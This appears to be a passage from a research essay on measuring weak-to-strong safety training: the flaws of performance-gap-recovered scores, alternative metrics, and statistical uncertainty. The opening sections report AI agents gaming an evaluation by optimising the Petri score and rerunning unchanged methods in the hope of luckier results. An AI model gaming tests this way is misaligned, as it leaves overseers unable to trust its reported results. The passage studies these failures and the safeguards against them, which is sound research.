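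The agents in that experiment optimised the Petri score itself, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent test. The same is true of another experiment, which resembles weak-to-strong training. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and closed 65% of the safety headroom, compared with 72% for the released version. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and kept the one with the best Petri score, so the improvement came from that feedback as well as from its own judgement. In weak-to-strong training, the student gets only the weak supervisor's labels.

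### Hiding tests and limiting feedback

Chen and colleagues made cheating harder than it had been in April. They stored the hidden data under an account the agents couldn't access, returned only overall scores, and had another model read each method's code before training. They also made the agents describe each method in writing before seeing its result.

Afterwards, a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26, an agent had scored an unchanged method again, hoping for a better result, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One of these reruns reached the top three in its ranking, but none of the 39 became a winning method. The monitor may have missed some cases because it relied partly on the agents' written reasoning.

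These precautions would suit a weak-to-strong safety study even if people do the research, because a person who reruns an experiment until it works inflates the score in the same way. The study could have four stages:

1. Develop methods on several datasets that differ in source, type of harm and language, and judge each method by its results on all of them.
2. Choose among a few finalists with a hidden dataset.
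3. Retrain the chosen method with new random seeds and report the average over all of them.
4. Score it once on data that played no part in any earlier choice.

During development, the server should round its scores and limit submissions. If it reported PGR only to the nearest 0.05, changing one answer in 1,000 would rarely change the reported score, so extracting labels would take much more work. The researchers should also report how many methods and seeds they tried, so that readers can judge how much of the best method's score might be luck.

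The final test should include a harm category and a language that were absent from development, and adaptive attacks on all three models. It also needs a different judge model or human raters, in case the search has exploited the first judge's mistakes. If the result is disappointing and the researchers then improve the method, the final test becomes another validation set, and they need new data for the next final test.

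## Scoring recovery when the ceiling model is not robust

Adaptive attacks can break a ceiling model as well as a student, because correct labels alone don't make a model robust. PGR still counts the ceiling model's score as full recovery. Burns and colleagues describe that score intuitively as "everything the strong model knows". This description makes sense for plain questions but less sense under attack, because a ceiling model may know that a request for a nerve agent is harmful and still answer it when an attacker presents it as role-play.

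As a result, PGR can look excellent even when every model is unsafe, and it can take almost any value when the ceiling model is barely better than the supervisor.

### A high PGR among unsafe models

The rest of this section uses the made-up safe-response rates in this table as its example. "Clean" requests are harmful requests without an attack.

| | Clean requests | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
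| Supervisor | 80% | 20% |
| Student | 90% | 30% |
| Ceiling model | 95% | 32% |

Under attack, the student gains 10 of a possible 12 points, so its PGR is 83%, but attacks still succeed on 70% of requests. In a more extreme case, if the three models gave safe responses to 1%, 1.9% and 2% of requests, the student's PGR would be 90% even though it failed on 98% of requests.

Trials that test whether a new drug is about as good as an established one have a similar problem. *Room for Improvement in Conducting and Reporting Non-Inferiority Randomized Controlled Trials* warns that a positive result can mean that both drugs work equally well or that neither works. A placebo group can distinguish these cases. The supervisor plays a similar role in PGR, but it only shows whether the other two models are better than it is, so all three can still be unsafe.

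### Small gaps and reversed signs

The most extreme PGR that Le and colleagues discuss in their text is 1,537.5%, for a Qwen student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF with the confidence loss. The student was 1.23 points more accurate than its supervisor on matched data, so the gap between supervisor and ceiling model must have been

1.23 / 15.375 = 0.08 points

The accuracies confirm this, with 87.97% for the supervisor, 89.20% for the student and 88.05% for the ceiling model. The test set has 1,222 pairs, so the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model is about one pair. If the ceiling model had judged one more pair correctly, PGR would have roughly halved, and one fewer would have made the denominator about zero.

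Retraining the same models could easily change the gap by more than that. The standard deviations across three runs were 0.48 points for the supervisor and 0.42 for the ceiling model, so the gap has a standard error of about 0.37 points. All four training methods had PGRs above 1,000% in this setting, but those figures are not very informative.

When the Qwen models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF were tested on RAIL instead, the supervisor and the ceiling model both scored 81.50%. The student with plain training gained 1.85 points, but its PGR is undefined because the gap between supervisor and ceiling is zero.

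If the ceiling model does worse than the supervisor, PGR rises as the student's accuracy falls. When Le and colleagues trained Qwen models on HelpSteer3 and tested them on Anthropic Helpful, the supervisor scored 59.43% and the ceiling model 58.40%, a gap of −1.03 points.

| Training method | Student's accuracy | Gain over supervisor | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM | 67.63% | 8.20 points | −796% |
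| Plain training | 59.39% | −0.04 points | 4% |
| Confidence loss | 57.85% | −1.58 points | 153% |
| ANCHOR | 56.82% | −2.61 points | 253% |

When the ceiling model does worse than its supervisor, better students have lower PGR. The same problem makes PGR unusable in the privacy experiment by Pawelczyk and colleagues.

One unstable PGR can also distort an average. With plain training, the six matched harmlessness results from Le and colleagues have an average PGR of 249%, but dividing their total gain (10.82 points) by their total gap (11.40 points) gives 95%. Almost all of the difference comes from the setting with the one-pair gap.

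### Six ways to score the example

Researchers can change the reference point, drop it, or account for how safe each model is without an attack. This table applies six measures to the same student. The 70% is the score of a separate ceiling model that received robustness training, and the 31% is predicted from the student's clean score.

| Measure | Formula | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
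| PGR under attack | (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor) | 10 / 12 | 83% |
| PGR with a clean ceiling | (student − supervisor) / (clean ceiling − supervisor) | 10 / 75 | 13% |
| Headroom closed | (student − supervisor) / (100 − supervisor) | 10 / 80 | 12.5% |
| Plain difference | student − supervisor | 30 − 20 | 10 points |
| PGR with a robustness-trained ceiling | (student − supervisor) / (robust ceiling − supervisor) | 10 / 50 | 20% |
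| Effective robustness | student − prediction from its clean score | 30 − 31 | −1 point |

All scores in the formulas are safe-response rates under attack, except the clean ceiling.

### PGR under attack

If every model faces the same attack method with the same budget, the student and the ceiling model differ only in their training labels. PGR then works well as a narrow measure of how much of the benefit of correct labels the student got from weak ones. Researchers need this measure to compare two ways of using weak labels.

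The drawback is that correct labels may help little under attack. In the example, they make the strong model only 12 points safer than the supervisor, so recovering most of that gap is a small achievement. A stronger attack would probably shrink the gap further and make PGR less stable.

### A ceiling measured without the attack

A researcher might replace the ceiling model's 32% with its clean score of 95%. The denominator is then large, so the result is stable. The target is also intuitive, since the strong model reaches 95% when nobody attacks it.

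But the ceiling model itself would score only 16% on this measure, because (32 − 20) / (95 − 20) is 0.16. Even a student trained on perfect labels would score far below 100%, and a reader who sees 13% may blame the labels for damage that the attack does to every model.

A ceiling for PGR should come from the same test conditions as the student's score. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) addresses a similar problem in AI agents. It measures how much performance an agent recovers after an early step goes wrong, compared with a fault-free run. Changing the pipeline's settings also changed results in the fault-free runs, on up to 39 of 120 test items for Llama 3.1 8B, so the study calculates a second ratio whose ceiling comes from the same settings as the faulty run.

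### Headroom closed and the plain difference

Chen and colleagues used the untrained model's score as the baseline for headroom closed. Using the supervisor's score instead makes the measure comparable with PGR. If attacks succeed 80% of the time against the supervisor and 70% against the student, the student has closed 12.5% of the gap between its supervisor's safety and perfect safety.

Headroom closed can't look good when the student is unsafe, and it doesn't need a ceiling model. It is also closely related to PGR:

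student's headroom closed = PGR × ceiling model's headroom closed

In the example, the ceiling model closes 12 of the 80 points, or 15%, and the student recovers 83% of that, so headroom closed is 12.5%. A low value can therefore come from poor labels, an unsafe ceiling model, or both, and headroom closed alone doesn't show which. It also becomes unstable if the supervisor is already close to perfect, as it might be on a saturated test.

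The score also depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose the strong model gave safe responses to 25% of the attacked requests before any safety training. Chen and colleagues would use that figure as the baseline, so by their calculation the student closed only 5 of 75 points, or 7%. Half of the student's lead over the supervisor existed before it was trained on any weak labels.

The plain difference of 10 points is the easiest result to understand and to test statistically, and no denominator can distort it. But equal differences can mean very different things. Going from 20% to 30% safe responses prevents one in eight of the attacks that used to succeed, while going from 89% to 99% prevents ten in eleven.

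### A ceiling model with robustness training

A ceiling model trained on attacks as well as correct labels, like the one Pawelczyk and colleagues used, is a more demanding reference. In the example, such a model scores 70% under attack, so the student's PGR falls from 83% to 20%. That score shows that the same strong model could be much safer, and it's a more realistic reference than perfect safety. It also leaves a large gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling, which makes PGR stable.

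But the 20% reflects both the student's weak labels and its lack of robustness training. A comparison isolates the effect of the labels only if the student and its ceiling model otherwise receive the same training. Burns and colleagues did this in one reward-modeling experiment. They trained the strong model on the text of the answers before it learned from weak labels, and gave the ceiling model the same extra training.

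Suppose a student trained on weak labels also receives robustness training and scores 55%. Its PGR against the robustness-trained ceiling is (55 − 20) / (70 − 20), or 70%. This figure reflects only the labels, whereas the 20% also reflects the training method.

The result still depends on how researchers train the ceiling model. If another method reached 80% instead of 70%, the student's PGR would fall even if the student didn't change. Pawelczyk and colleagues chose their ceiling model for its balance between robustness and ordinary accuracy, so it may not be the most robust one they could have trained. Robustness training might also make a chatbot refuse harmless requests. Researchers should therefore describe the training method and report how many harmless requests the ceiling model answers.

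### Effective robustness

A model that is safer on clean requests is often safer under attack too, even if it has no special resistance to attacks. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to separate robustness to a shift from accuracy on the original data. They compare a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on shifted data with one whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still more accurate on the shifted data, but it loses 14 points where the first loses 5.

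To find out what drop to expect, Taori and colleagues tested 78 standard image classifiers that had no robustness training. Accuracy on ordinary images predicted accuracy on shifted images well. They then defined

effective robustness = actual score under shift − score predicted from the clean score

*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) describes how to predict a new model's accuracy on shifted data from its accuracy on clean data. Researchers collect both accuracies for a group of reference models, convert each accuracy *x* to its logit, ln(*x*) − ln(1 − *x*), and fit a straight line to the converted values. They then use this line to predict the new model's shifted accuracy.

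In the running example, suppose the attack divides the odds of a safe response by 20, based on the line fitted to other safety-trained models. The student responds safely to 90% of clean requests, so its odds are 9 to 1. Dividing by 20 gives odds of 0.45 to 1, or a predicted safe-response rate of 31.0% under attack.

| | Clean | Predicted under attack | Actual under attack | Effective robustness |
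|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 80% | 16.7% | 20% | 3.3 points |
| Student | 90% | 31.0% | 30% | −1.0 points |
| Ceiling model | 95% | 48.7% | 32% | −16.7 points |

The student's 10-point lead over its supervisor under attack is therefore no larger than its safer behaviour on clean requests would predict. Weak supervision made the student safer in general but no harder to attack. None of the other five measures would show this.

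But effective robustness ranks the supervisor first, although the supervisor is the least safe of the three under attack. A model can also improve its effective robustness by getting worse on clean requests. Taori and colleagues saw this in models trained on adversarial images. On a test of small changes between video frames, these models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but the ResNet-50 classifiers among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the ordinary ResNet-50.

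For this reason, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, which is how much a robustness method raises a model's score under distribution shift. In the example, robustness training raises the ceiling model's score under attack from 32% to 70%, a relative robustness of 38 points. A useful method should improve both measures.

The bigger obstacle is making a reliable prediction, which requires many reference models. Taori and colleagues found that a single straight line didn't fit every test. One test consisted of images chosen because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored near chance on these images, while accuracy rose steeply among better models. An adaptive attack also selects inputs that a model gets wrong, and does so separately for each model, so the trend could be just as irregular.

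The reference models should also have similar training data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) notes that the original measure uses a single clean test set. A test set that matches one model's training data may differ from another's, which would lower the second model's clean score and make it look more robust than it is. For now, effective robustness seems better suited to testing many models on translated requests or stored attacks than to testing three models under adaptive attack.

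### Splitting the student's shortfall

None of the ratios shows directly how much better labels would help. A simple subtraction does. The student falls 100 − student points short of perfect safety. Subtracting and then adding the ceiling model's score gives

100 − student = (100 − ceiling) + (ceiling − student)

In the example, the student falls 70 points short of perfect safety. The ceiling model falls 68 points short, and weak labels account for the other 2. Le and colleagues use the same logic in their breakdown across datasets, but they compare against a model trained on the new dataset instead of perfect safety.

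The 68 points are the failures that would remain even with a perfect supervisor. Reducing them takes different training data, another training method or outside safeguards. The 2 points are the safety gain from correcting every label and changing nothing else. This gain is negative if the student is safer than the ceiling model.

The split depends on the training method, so a small label effect under ordinary training may not stay small:

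| Training | Ceiling model | Student | Shortfall with correct labels | Added by weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32% | 30% | 68 points | 2 points |
| With robustness training | 70% | 55% | 30 points | 15 points |

Once robustness training removes most of the failures with other causes, weak labels account for a third of the failures that remain. Under ordinary training, a developer might conclude that label quality hardly matters. This difference could arise if the supervisor often mislabels disguised requests. Those mistakes do little harm when the training data contains only plain requests, but a great deal once it includes disguised ones.

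The order of improvements therefore affects how much credit each one gets. Starting from the ordinary student at 30%, correct labels alone add 2 points, robustness training alone adds 25, and both together add 40. The remaining 13 points can't be credited to either improvement alone.

### Uncertainty with 200 prompts

All these scores come from a limited number of prompts. With 200 prompts per model, the supervisor in the example gives 40 safe responses, the student 60 and the ceiling model 64. If the ceiling model had failed on four more prompts, PGR would have been 100% instead of 83%.

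Statisticians have studied a ratio of the same form in drug trials. Tang, Yu and Tang (2014), in *Testing non-inferiority of a new treatment in three-arm clinical trials*, consider trials that compare a new drug, an established drug and a placebo, with a yes-or-no outcome for each patient. The aim is to show that the new drug keeps at least a share *θ* of the established drug's benefit over the placebo. If the student is the new drug, the ceiling model is the established drug and the supervisor is the placebo, this means showing that PGR is at least *θ*.

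The first requirement is to show that the established drug beats the placebo. Researchers can then avoid dividing by an uncertain gap by testing whether this quantity is greater than zero:

ψ = student − *θ* × ceiling − (1 − *θ*) × supervisor

To test whether the student recovered at least half of the gap, set *θ* to 0.5. Then ψ is 30 − 16 − 10, or 4 points. If the three models' results are independent, its standard error is the square root of

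student's variance + *θ*² × ceiling's variance + (1 − *θ*)² × supervisor's variance

where each variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/200 for a safe-response rate *p*. This gives 3.9 points, about as large as ψ itself. Despite a measured PGR of 83%, 200 prompts can't establish that the student recovered even half of the gap.

A 95% confidence interval for PGR consists of every *θ* for which ψ is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. The next table compares this interval with the intervals for other measures, calculated by standard methods.

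| Measure | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| PGR under attack | 83% | 17% to 232% |
| PGR with a robustness-trained ceiling | 20% | 3% to 35% |
| Headroom closed | 12.5% | 2% to 22% |
| Student minus supervisor | 10 points | 2 to 18 points |
| Ceiling model minus supervisor | 12 points | 3 to 21 points |
| Added by weak labels | 2 points | −7 to 11 points |

The data show that the student is probably safer than its supervisor, but they give almost no information about how much of the gap it recovered. The loss from using weak labels could be anywhere from 0 to 11 points.

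With 2,000 prompts per model and the same rates, the interval for PGR would narrow to 63% to 108%. Giving all three models the same prompts also narrows the interval, because some prompts are hard for every model and the models' results then rise and fall together. If the correlation between each pair of models were 0.5, the interval with 200 prompts would be 38% to 156%.

Researchers can account for this correlation with a paired bootstrap. They draw 200 prompts at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and keep the three models' results for each prompt together. They then recalculate the scores, and repeat this thousands of times to see how much the scores vary.

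Small samples need care. Tang and colleagues simulated trials with 30 or 60 patients. One common test should find a nonexistent benefit 5% of the time, but its median rate was 6.5%, compared with 4.9% for a bootstrap version. A single harm category with 25 requests per model is about as small, although models that share prompts would need a paired version of the method.

These intervals account only for variation from the choice of prompts. Retraining the models or restarting the attack adds more variation, so researchers should repeat both and include the differences between runs in the intervals.

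### When to withhold PGR

PGR has no useful interpretation unless the ceiling model is clearly better than the supervisor. It is clearly better in the example, because the interval for their difference lies entirely above zero. If the ceiling model had scored 25% instead of 32%, the gap would have been 5 points, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The true gap could then be zero or negative, and the interval for PGR would be unbounded.

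Researchers should withhold PGR in that case and report the three scores and their differences. They should do the same if the ceiling model is clearly worse than the supervisor, and also explain why correct labels didn't help. A PGR with a finite but very wide interval, such as 17% to 232%, can appear in a full table but should not be a headline result.

It is best to set the rule before the test, because researchers who see the results first may be tempted to drop a PGR of −796% and keep one of 1,537.5%, when neither is reliable. Even a rule fixed in advance introduces some bias in a study with many datasets, because gaps that only just pass tend to be overestimates, which makes the PGRs based on them too low. For an overall figure, it is safer to divide the total gain across all datasets by the total gap, as in the calculation that gave 95% for Le and colleagues' results. The total gap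 must still be clearly above zero.

### A minimum set of figures

These arguments suggest reporting at least the following for each test, whether it uses matched data, an unseen harm category, another language or an attack:

1. The safe-response rates of the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model, with the number of prompts and, for attacks, the attacker's method and budget.
2. The strong model's rate before safety training, so that readers can see what it could already do.
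3. The share of harmless requests that each model answers.
4. The student's gain over its supervisor and the gap between supervisor and ceiling model, each with a confidence interval.
5. The two parts of the student's shortfall, also with intervals.
6. PGR with its interval, if the gap is clearly above zero, and otherwise a note that the researchers withheld it.

If the ceiling model fails often under attack, the study should add a second ceiling model and a second student, both with robustness training. Without them, the study can't show whether weak labels would still cause little loss of safety once the training method improves. For tests in other languages, a ceiling model trained in the target language serves a similar purpose.

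Readers can calculate headroom closed from the first item, so it doesn't need a separate entry. Effective robustness is worth adding only when there are results from enough reference models on the same test to support a prediction. In an abstract with room for one result, the student's and ceiling model's attack success rates are more informative than PGR. In the example, readers can see from "70% with weak labels and 68% with correct ones" that the model is unsafe and that better labels alone would probably not fix it.
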